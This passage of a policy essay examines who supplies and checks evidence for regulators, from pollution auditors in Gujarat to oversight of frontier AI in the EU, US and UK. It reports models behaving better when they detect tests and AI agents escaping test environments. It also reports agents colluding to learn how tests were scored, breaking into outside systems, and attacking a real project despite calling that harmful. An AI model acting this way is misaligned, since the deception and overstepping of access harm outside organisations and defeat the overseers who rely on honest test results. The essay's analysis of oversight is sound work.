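Company employees can also do public work without formal delegation. In a secondment, a firm lends an employee to the regulator for a fixed period, after which the employee returns. A secondee who assesses the firm's application will therefore be thinking about future colleagues. Someone the regulator hires outright has left the company, but may bring its assumptions with them or hope to go back. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety when the MAX crashed, had come from the aircraft makers' trade association after an earlier career at the FAA. That background could make an official too sympathetic to manufacturers or harder for them to fool, and job history alone doesn't show which.

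Companies have a less visible role on the committees that write technical standards. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or border control, to make the systems accurate and allow people to oversee them. It leaves the details to European standards bodies, whose working groups include company staff. A provider that follows an officially published standard is legally presumed to have complied.

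Some of the questions a committee settles are political, even though it may appear only to inform the regulator. Just Security's *The Handover of AI Standard-Setting* gives the example of a system whose most accurate and secure form is one that people can't effectively oversee. Engineers can measure how much accuracy a simpler system would lose, but deciding how much to give up for the sake of oversight is a value judgement of the kind that Wagner found hidden inside technical reasoning. The European Commission can refuse to publish a standard, so the committee is again formally subordinate, but this check depends on officials being able to spot a weak standard.

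Just Security argues that industry members of the working groups have an incentive to keep standards loose, and that the bodies writing the standards often lack money. But no standard may be worse. The bodies missed their August 2025 deadline, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. In the meantime, providers are deciding for themselves what compliance means, and courts may later treat those providers' documents as the working definition. Just Security proposes asking whether a regulator can measure a provider against anything other than the provider's own choices. Even a loose standard from a mixed committee would pass that test more often than a provider's private one.

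### Whether regulators can do without company experts

Most people who understand a new flight-control system work for the company that built it. A regulator that refused to deal with them would know less and make worse decisions, and its ignorance wouldn't make those decisions more legitimate. Peter holds that a decision is illegitimate if the people making it ignore available expertise. That view counts against excluding companies as well as against deferring to them.

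This is a better argument for having company experts inform the regulator, and for the regulator hiring some of them, than for letting them do the assessing while the company still pays them. The regulator could question the same engineers and have its own staff reach the conclusion. The main obstacle is cost, because the FAA would need many more engineers, at salaries that can compete with Boeing's.

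Defenders of mixed arrangements say that disclosure, recusal and balanced panels can limit the harm. Disclosure takes little effort, but a bare list of interests doesn't reveal much, since it may not distinguish a single paid lecture ten years ago from a current salary. Kraak (2023), in *Examining Conflicts of Interest for Professional Service within the 2020 Dietary Guidelines*, criticises a study for listing the industry ties of 20 American government advisers on nutrition without context, which left readers unable to judge how serious any of them was.

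Rules also have to be binding, because companies that choose their own panel members have little reason to choose stricter ones. FDA's guidance on GRAS panels recommends disclosing financial ties, choosing new members for each panel and keeping organisers off it. The guidance is voluntary, and Matouskova and colleagues found that none of the panels in the three years after FDA published the draft had followed it.

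EFSA can waive its binding rules on competing interests for people whose knowledge it needs. For *Public health aspects of Vibrio spp. related to the consumption of seafood*, an assessment of bacteria in seafood, it let an expert with competing interests join the discussions and help with the drafting, but not chair the group or act as its rapporteur. It recorded the interests in the minutes. This arrangement keeps the expert's knowledge while leaving others in charge, and is probably close to the best compromise available. Letting the expert help with the drafting is doubtful, though, because it raises the framing problem that worried the judges in *Greene County*. An expert can usually pass on the same knowledge by answering questions and commenting on someone else's draft.

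## What makes an outside check independent

A regulator that can't assess a company's evidence itself, and doesn't want the company's own staff to do it, can turn to an outside checker such as an auditor or a testing laboratory. Nearly all such checkers call themselves independent, but their independence depends on who chooses them, who pays them, what they may see, who may publish their findings, and who bears the consequences if they are wrong. Each of these conditions can fail on its own, and one failure may be enough to spoil the check.

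### How each condition can fail

Companies that choose their own checkers can shop for a lenient one. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, recalls that before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of securities looked for a credit-rating agency that would approve their securities, which pressured competing agencies to be lenient. This pressure didn't require bribery, because an agency known for strictness would lose business.

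Payment can have a similar effect. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

A checker can also depend on a company that doesn't pay it. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) imagines a man who founds an AI company with his sister, gives her his shares and starts an evaluation organisation with money from their father's charity. While he is evaluating the company, she offers him a job at four times his salary. He also worries that he won't be invited to do the next evaluation if his report is harsh. Bak-Coleman uses the story to criticise the independence conditions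 set out by the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of AI testing organisations. He argues that they overlook pending job offers and let donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The story is a caricature, and gaps in the conditions don't show that anyone has exploited them. But the worry about future invitations applies to any evaluator that needs a developer's permission to work.

A checker with no ties to a company may still see too little of it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, describe how an audit can correctly find that a developer's main product is well controlled while missing a riskier model elsewhere in the company. They also report that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments.

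A regulated party that controls publication can disclose results selectively even when every evaluator is honest. A developer that hires three evaluators and publishes only the most favourable report gains the same advantage as a firm that repeats a safety test until it passes.

The last condition is that the checker or its backers lose something when the check is wrong. Weil gives the example of Underwriters Laboratories, which began in 1894 with the backing of fire insurers who wanted honest assessments of electrical equipment. If the laboratory passed something dangerous and a building burned down, the insurers had to pay. An auditor who has already been paid loses nothing by being wrong unless someone finds out.

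### An experiment with pollution auditors

Duflo and her co-authors tested what happens when a regulator changes several of these conditions at once. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit a yearly audit, with measurements of their waste water and smoke. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private audit firm. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the state's pollution control board could strike off an auditor who filed a false report.

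Nobody trusted the audit reports. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

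Towards the end of the second year the colleges took readings in both groups, which showed how far the auditors' numbers were from the truth:

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the legal limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Soot and dust readings just below the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

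"Just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Auditors in the old system seem to have made up numbers that would show compliance without attracting attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. The improvement can't be due to better auditors signing up, because audit firms that worked in both systems at the same time reported higher pollution in the new one.

About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than the other plants, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by the four economists' own research network, puts the reduction at 28%. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When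 the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, it shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose, because the plants that cleaned up were the worst polluters. The board's enforcement practice probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off power and water in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was less than 1.5 times the limit. Plants changed what they did in response to honest reports only where they could expect the regulator to act on those reports.

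The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant, including the plants' cleanup spending, and the benefit at $7,300. They warn that both estimates rest on strong assumptions.

### How far the result travels

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Some clues are that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and that auditors in the old system became more accurate after a college had rechecked one of their plants. Duflo and colleagues think each part depends on the others, because without rechecks auditors could take the higher pay and change nothing, and without random assignment a lenient auditor would still attract clients.

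Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015, using software so that officials can't influence who audits whom. Adoption is a sign of official confidence, but nobody appears to have repeated the experiment in another place or industry. India's national audit rules of 2025 copy part of the design. According to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance*, they assign auditors at random and bar those with financial or professional ties to a project. But Mongabay India (2025) reports that the rules leave payment to later government guidelines and don't mention the conflict of interest that payment can create.

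Gujarat had advantages that many regulators lack. A second team could repeat a measurement within days, using the same equipment, and compare the results, whereas repeating a long-term rat study takes years. Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and, in the first year, 42 audit firms to share among them. Frontier AI (the most capable models) has only a few developers, and choosing at random among three evaluators would achieve little if all three depended on those developers for work.

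The findings about the auditors seem more likely to hold elsewhere, because they depend little on what the auditors were measuring. Severe formal penalties had not kept the auditors honest, and the same audit firms behaved differently once the incentives changed.

### What an AI auditor needs to see

Even in the new system, auditors in Gujarat arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could have switched on its filters for the day. Evaluators of AI models have a related problem, because some models can detect a test and behave better during it.

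Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state how much confidence an audit deserves, and propose four "AI Assurance Levels". Each adds to the access of the one before:

| Level | Usual length | What the auditor can use |
|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, its written reasoning, the option of switching off safety filters, and a few internal documents |
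| 2, moderate | Months or more | A partial view of the model's inner workings, samples of training logs, records of computing use, full safety documents and staff interviews |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, more extensive continuous monitoring, and authority to examine any area of concern |
| 4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance, enough to detect active deception |

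They call level 1 the best of current practice and recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, and expected it to become workable by the middle of 2026. The two highest levels aren't yet feasible. This matters to a regulator because an auditor at level 1 still relies heavily on what the company says, and audits at the lower levels can catch honest mistakes but are much less likely to catch fraud.

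Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, argues that querying a model from outside is no longer enough to test for deception or loss of human control. In one experiment, researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model considered that it might be in a test, its rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%.

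Evaluators who read only a model's reasoning can miss signs that it knows it is being tested. Anthropic looked inside its model Mythos Preview for signs of test awareness and found unspoken awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned it in only 0.8%. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to have the raw reasoning, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the ability to train the model further, and its activations, which are its internal states while it produces an answer. Apollo also thinks outside evaluators should normally get the same access as the developer's own testers.

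Apollo is an evaluator that works with the leading developers, so it would benefit from a rule that gave evaluators more access. The measurements it reports deserve more weight than its recommendations. Those measurements came from work with OpenAI and from Anthropic's own research, and neither developer had an obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own tests. They support the claim that outside queries can give misleading results, but they don't show how much access would be enough.

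Deeper access can also make an evaluator more dependent on the developer. A developer that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it, so an evaluator whose methods require that access has more to lose by writing a harsh report. A legal right to access would avoid this.

Developers object that wide access could expose trade secrets or let someone steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret too, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in which AVERI tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite without seeing the weights or showing Google the questions. Both sides approved the code, then the encrypted questions and the weights went into a sealed part of Google's computers. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the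 answers. The trial shows that confidentiality is a weaker excuse for refusing outside tests than it used to be. But it covered only a small model's answers to safety questions, which is much less than Apollo is asking for.

### Licensed private verifiers

The law professor Gillian Hadfield proposes that governments set the safety outcomes they want, license private regulators, and require developers to pay them for oversight. Dean Ball, a policy writer, has argued for a version he calls private governance, and a non-profit called Fathom has turned it into model legislation. Supporters argue that legislators understand AI less well than developers do and that fixed rules can't keep up with the technology. They argue that private verifiers would be closer to it and that competition would push them to improve their methods. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) adds that the organisations that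 build the models now also decide what counts as passing.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* proposes making verification compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. Fathom promotes the model but concedes that the choice between one verifier and a competitive market is still open.

Weil, a senior fellow at the Institute for Law & AI, objects that under the main American bills, developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers. A verifier that wants repeat business then has a reason to be lenient, so competition among verifiers makes their checks worse. Some bills would also protect certified developers from lawsuits. A developer then needs to do only what earns the certificate, even if another precaution would prevent more harm. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026)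 also warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people.

Supporters reply that the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that grades too easily. Weil answers that officials would need the expertise to review technical judgements, and that if they had it, there would be much less reason to hire private verifiers.

This reply is strong, but the Gujarat example suggests a partial answer. Developers could pay into a common fund, a public body could assign the verifiers, and a second verifier could repeat a random share of the tests. Officials could then notice if one verifier's results were consistently more favorable than the others', without having to judge the methods. Verifiers would still compete, but on their record of accuracy. Officials would need more expertise when two verifiers used different methods and disagreed, which would probably happen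 often in a young field.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that developers now select the firms that do outside assessments. A funding plan in Tech Policy Press addresses a related problem, that many assessors are small and could easily become dependent on the companies they assess.

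### Making insurers pay for mistakes

Weil proposes requiring developers to carry liability insurance. The insurer would assess the developer, or hire an evaluator, and would pay claims if the developer caused harm. It would have reason to judge the risk accurately, because it would lose money if it underestimated the risk and lose the client if it overestimated it. LawAI points out that an insurer also gains from reducing risk after selling a policy, which is why car insurers pay for safety training and monitor driving. The government would set the minimum cover and check that insurers could pay, neither of which takes expertise in AI.

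The main weakness, which Weil acknowledges, is that insurers can't pay for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can't lose more than that, so it would need to charge only about $10 million a year for the risk, or 1% of the expected harm. A developer who judged the danger by the premium would think it was minor.

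Weil therefore wants insurers to publish their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones, and wants public oversight of the extreme risks to continue. He also suggests making all frontier developers share the cost of any catastrophe one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do. His best argument is that many precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, also make a catastrophe less likely.

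Insurers may not be able to judge even the ordinary risks. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says they can't see which models their customers run or whether the safeguards those customers describe exist. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify such things. CSIS is describing businesses that use AI, whereas an insurer could demand more information from a handful of developers. Having money at stake gives an insurer a reason to look, but it would still need the access that Apollo and Brundage are asking for.

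### State laboratories, paid opponents and penalties

Governments could also do without private verifiers. A state laboratory would produce new evidence, a paid opponent would look for faults in the company's evidence, and penalties would make false evidence riskier to submit.

Government testing gives the public the most control, but it also costs the public the most. ARI (2026), an American group that campaigns for AI regulation, proposes that the federal government test models and inspect safety practices at each major developer from the outset. Accredited private verifiers might help later, but only the government could impose binding consequences. The government would have to pay for computing power and for staff whom developers also want to hire, though it could charge developers a fee to cover some of the cost.

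Lack of knowledge is a harder problem than lack of money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes, in its comments on a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, that there are no agreed ways to measure some of the gravest risks, including loss of control. Under the framework, the government's testing centre would develop the methods later, together with the firms it would measure. A laboratory with its own computers and scientists can still depend on developers to define a dangerous result. Governments may also use such a laboratory sparingly, as the European Union does by reserving its verification studies for serious controversies.

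The attraction of a paid opponent is that it doesn't have to be independent. Its job would be to find the missing study, the insensitive test or the alternative the applicant never considered, and the regulator would still decide. The objectors in *Greene County* wanted to do this work but couldn't afford the experts. It needn't cost much. If a company spent $20 million on tests, a 5% levy would give its opponent $1 million. That wouldn't pay for many new experiments, but it could pay several specialists to review the file for months.

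The main weakness of relying on an opponent whose job is to object is that it will object to everything. European environmental groups supported regulating nearly every hazardous chemical, so regulators could learn little from that support about which ones were worst. The regulator should judge the opponent's specific findings and give no weight to the mere fact that it objects. The opponent would also need to see confidential material, and somebody other than the applicant would have to choose it. Answering objections takes time, so good products would sometimes reach people later.

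Penalties for false or incomplete submissions cost the government least, but they deter a company only if it expects to be caught. The old system in Gujarat had penalties for false submissions but did not detect them. Suppose hiding a bad result is worth $200 million to a developer. To deter it, the fine must exceed $4 billion if the chance of discovery is 5%, but only $500 million if the chance is 40%.

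Whistleblowers can make discovery more likely, especially of omissions, because an employee may know about a test that never reached the regulator. Ball and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, discuss whistleblower protection and disclosure rules in The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*. Protection costs little public money, but employees who speak up may still damage their careers, and the best-informed employees often have the most to lose.

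It is also hard to say when a submission is incomplete. A false number is a clear offence, but developers run many informal tests, and a duty to report all of them would make the important ones hard to find. A narrower duty would need a definition of what is important. The Institute for Security and Technology complains that the framework it reviewed makes whistleblower protection depend on "severe risk" without defining the term. An engineer who has to guess whether a worrying result qualifies may well not report it.

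## Public decisions about frontier AI and whose evidence they rest on

In 2026 governments began using real powers over frontier AI models, while most of the evidence about each model still came from the company that built it. As with other regulators, the questions are who produced the evidence, who else can check it, who can see and contest it, and whether the public body can refuse. Unlike a pesticide maker, though, an AI developer in Europe or America can usually release a model without anyone's approval, so if officials find the evidence inconclusive and do nothing, the model goes on sale.

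### What the European Commission can demand

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of models powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk must evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. They can sign an official code of practice or meet the requirements of its three chapters in another way, as Mätzler explains in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Either way, the developer runs the tests and interprets the results.

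Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to check this work. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that host it, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of what the evaluators do, which helps keep test questions secret. Most outside evaluators have had much less access. Because the law requires developers to give the Commission this access, they can't end it over a harsh report.

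The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models. It must take into account whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. A recent contract doesn't automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might leave very few people to appoint, since evaluators have so far needed developers' cooperation to do their work. The regulation requires a developer's outside lawyers and technical advisers to tell the Commission if they join the company within three years of an investigation, but oddly, it sets no similar rule for the experts who evaluated the model.

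Access helps a regulator only if its staff have time to use it. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reports that the European Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, says the Commission's first questions went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other companies. That is about one staff member per company, although the unit will presumably concentrate on the few most capable models. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) announced a panel of 60 outside scientists to advise on enforcement. Most of them work in academia, and the Commission publishes their declarations of interest.

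A developer facing a fine has far more opportunity to contest the case than outsiders do. It receives the Commission's preliminary findings and the documents cited in them, and has at least 21 days to answer. A company that builds products on the model and has filed a complaint may give its views before the Commission closes the case, but the regulation gives no such right to people harmed by the model. The regulation also keeps business secrets in the file confidential. EFSA must publish the studies behind a pesticide application, but nothing in this regulation gives the public similar access to a developer's tests.

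The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. In urgent cases it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but only if there is already a prima facie case that the developer has broken the Act. The defence of company testing in *Blaise* doesn't apply to AI, because it relied partly on applicants having to prove their case before they could sell anything.

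### Questions to OpenAI and Anthropic

In the summer of 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers on their own) escaped from test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the European Commission. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), summarising Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), reports that the Commission's AI Office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said in October that the office was asking developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models.

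Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigations could open in December or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. The Commission said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies.

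The AI Office rejected the voluntary documents and asked for more, which is a good sign that it doesn't simply accept what companies tell it. But although the Commission can fine a provider under the Act for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, which makes them riskier to give, the replies are still testimony from the companies under suspicion. The organisations that the agents broke into may have better evidence, since they have their own records, which the developers don't control. The Commission has asked whether any of those organisations are in the EU.

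The Commission may also have no authority over these incidents. The Act doesn't cover models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Huxiu argues that the duties to document, test and secure a model all depend on its being on the market, and that the runaway models were still in internal testing. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Soares (2026) wrote in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that legal experts doubted how far the EU's powers reach. By then Google had reported a similar incident.

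A research exemption makes sense for a prototype that never leaves the laboratory, because the public isn't exposed to it, but much less sense for a test in which the model can reach the internet. The exemption also applies when nobody outside the company knows anything about the model, so the Commission would be most dependent on the developer when it had the least right to ask questions. The Commission can't solve this by interpreting the Act too broadly, because its authority over developers comes from the Act. If judges decide that the Act excludes internal testing, only legislators can properly change that.

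### The American framework that nobody may read

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and Just Security argues that the president couldn't lawfully have created one without a statute authorizing it. According to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, Anthropic and OpenAI had been offering models to a testing centre in the Commerce Department since 2024.

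The government soon went well beyond voluntary measures. According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They became available again on 1 July. The Brennan Center (2026) called the action a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using one of the models, Claude Fable 5, and PYMNTS attributes it to potential security concerns. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations that officials had vetted, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats both episodes as proof that the order had really created a preapproval system.

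In some respects this arrangement is stronger than Europe's. Government staff can test a model before the public gets it, and the government showed in June that it can stop a release. But outsiders can see almost none of this process. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* says that officials reportedly finalised the framework in early August but declined to publish it. Conner's open questions include which models it covers, who may read it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with other governments. In November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that officials were still refusing to publish it.

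Government testing can therefore fail the public even if it is excellent. Officials may have spent weeks testing Anthropic's models in June, found a serious danger and lifted the ban once the company had fixed it, or they may have reacted to an alarming story and then changed their minds. The public record would look the same either way. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, suspected something closer to the second and called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan worked for a rival administration and may be wrong, but the government hasn't published anything that would refute him.

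Some secrecy is reasonable, to protect the test questions and because a detailed report on what a model can do to a computer network might help criminals. But driving examiners keep the test route secret without hiding which skills drivers need or how many mistakes they may make. The government could similarly publish which models it tests, what dangers it looks for, who decides, and brief reasons after each decision. Members of Congress with security clearance could review the rest.

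Secrecy also weakens the courts' oversight of these decisions. A developer that needs the government's goodwill for its next release has a strong reason not to sue, and if officials allow a dangerous model to be released, outsiders may not know there was a decision to challenge.

In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) argues that the order contains the basis of a workable system and that its main fault is being voluntary. A statute making the tests compulsory would give the government's authority a firmer basis and end what Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes as case-by-case intervention without clear rules. But Congress would also have to require publication, because citizens would still get no reasons for decisions if compulsory tests were run under secret rules.

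### State laws that rely on publicity

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including how much outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the state doesn't test the models and can't block a release.

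Citizens can read something about every major model, but nearly all of it comes from the developer. Under SB 53, the attorney general can punish a company for breaking its published promises, which gives the company a reason to promise little. The law therefore mostly fails Just Security's test of whether a regulator can judge a firm by anything other than the firm's own choices.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Under the statute, loss of control over a model is a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if it occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company might not qualify on either ground. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, but the public will get an anonymised yearly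 summary.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The bill that the legislature first passed would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments that brought the bill close to California's law and removed this ban, the part of the bill that came closest to a power of refusal.

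Huxiu points out that in American state laws the main disclosure duties still begin when a developer deploys a model. The laws reach earlier stages only indirectly, through yearly outside audits and assessments of the risks of internal use. An executive order of December 2025, summarised by Morrison Foerster (2025), seeks a uniform federal policy that would override state AI laws. If Congress enacted such a policy without adding disclosure duties of its own, Americans would lose the published summaries and couldn't read the framework that remained.

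### A public body that does its own tests

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with its own staff, so its results are independent evidence, unlike a developer's. During one of its tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real software project. The institute said that no harm resulted, and in October it published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked as often as before, even though it often said that attacking would be harmful when asked separately.

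A developer is unlikely to welcome a report like this about its own product, and the decision to publish didn't depend on the developer's marketing plans. But the institute was also defending itself. It had run the test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, so it had some reason to emphasise the model's behaviour over its own choices. Anthropic, if anything, had reason to do the reverse, but in its own assessment, published in October, it called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That admission, from the company that sells the model, is strong evidence that the institute wasn't just shifting the blame.

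Readers could compare two accounts from parties with different interests, which they can't do for the American tests. But the institute isn't a regulator. It can't block a release, and it depends on developers to let it test models beforehand.

| | Who produces most of the evidence | Who else can check it | Who can see and contest it | Can the public body refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developer | Commission and its experts, with deep access | Mainly the developer | Yes, if it finds a breach of the Act |
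| US federal framework | Developer and government testers | Government testers | Unclear, because the rules are secret | In practice, yes |
| California's SB 53 | Developer | Nobody by right | The public can read summaries | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The developer | The public can read what the institute publishes | No |

Each arrangement lacks something that another one has. A government could combine their strengths by giving a public laboratory the same legal access as the Commission, publishing the laboratory's findings as the British institute does, and letting a regulator act on them. The hard part would be paying for enough staff and getting developers and legislators to accept delays to releases.

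### What the incidents revealed about disclosure

Disclosure rules matter most when a developer has bad news to report. OpenAI announced in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but did not publish its full report until 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same month by the independent evaluation group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored.

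METR needed records of the agents' actions and reasoning to reach such findings, and OpenAI held those records. The investigation was therefore an independent evaluation of evidence from the regulated party, like EPA's work on Syngenta's rat studies. But EPA can demand missing data and refuse approval if it doesn't get them. METR is a private group with no such powers, so it can't be sure it received every relevant record.

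OpenAI's willingness to be investigated deserves some credit, because a company with more to hide might have refused. Huxiu is more critical. It reports that, according to an investigation by safety experts, OpenAI staff had noticed unusual communication between agents during testing in May and let training continue. It also complains that OpenAI avoided the question of whether its safety culture was at fault in its own report on the matter. A regulator deciding whether to trust a developer with the next model needs to know what the managers knew as well as what the model did, and a developer can describe the model's behavior accurately while saying little about its managers.

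The Australian government at first lacked even an accurate description of what had happened when an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach occurred in June, but the government learned of it only in September, Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

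Both judgements can be right. Even if the breach did little damage, for about three months the government couldn't assess the damage for itself, warn anyone or decide whether to keep allowing such agents near its systems. Officials also had no reason to find OpenAI's silence significant, since they weren't expecting a report. A legal deadline for reporting would help if a company had known of a breach and kept quiet, but not if it hadn't noticed, and the delay alone doesn't show which happened. A regulator would need to ask when the company found out and see the records that support its answer.

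Employees are often the only people who could contradict a company's answer to a question like that. On 9 October OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company told the Associated Press that an investigation had found they broke company policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was the manner of communication with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job.

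Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI investigated its own employees, and its reputation is at stake, as are the researchers' careers. A company may have good reasons to control confidential material, even when the recipient is a respected evaluator. But whoever is telling the truth, the dispute is a problem for an outside evaluator that depends on a developer's staff for information. The three researchers said they feared that the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. If their colleagues conclude that they might be fired for speaking frankly with METR, its next report will contain less information, and readers won't be able to tell that anything is missing.

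The law offers such employees only partial protection. SB 53 protects certain staff who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general, federal authorities or colleagues with power to investigate, but it doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, which at least gives employees a public body to talk to. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI concludes from the summer's incidents that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient" and wants compulsory reporting and a power to investigate serious cases. The power to investigate matters more, because a compulsory report is still the company's own account.

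### Who supplies the evidence for AI rules

A government hears from many more people when it writes general rules on AI than when it judges a single model. American agencies publish proposals and invite comments from anyone. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) examined 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. They looked for signs that AI companies swamp this process with technical material that officials can't check.

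They found nearly the reverse. In comments of typical length, businesses cited about four sources each, trade associations nearly seven, and universities and civil society groups more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. About half of businesses' comments cited the company's own work, a share not reliably different from other groups'. Thirty-eight commenters, including 13 civil society organisations and 10 businesses, made over half of all self-citations.

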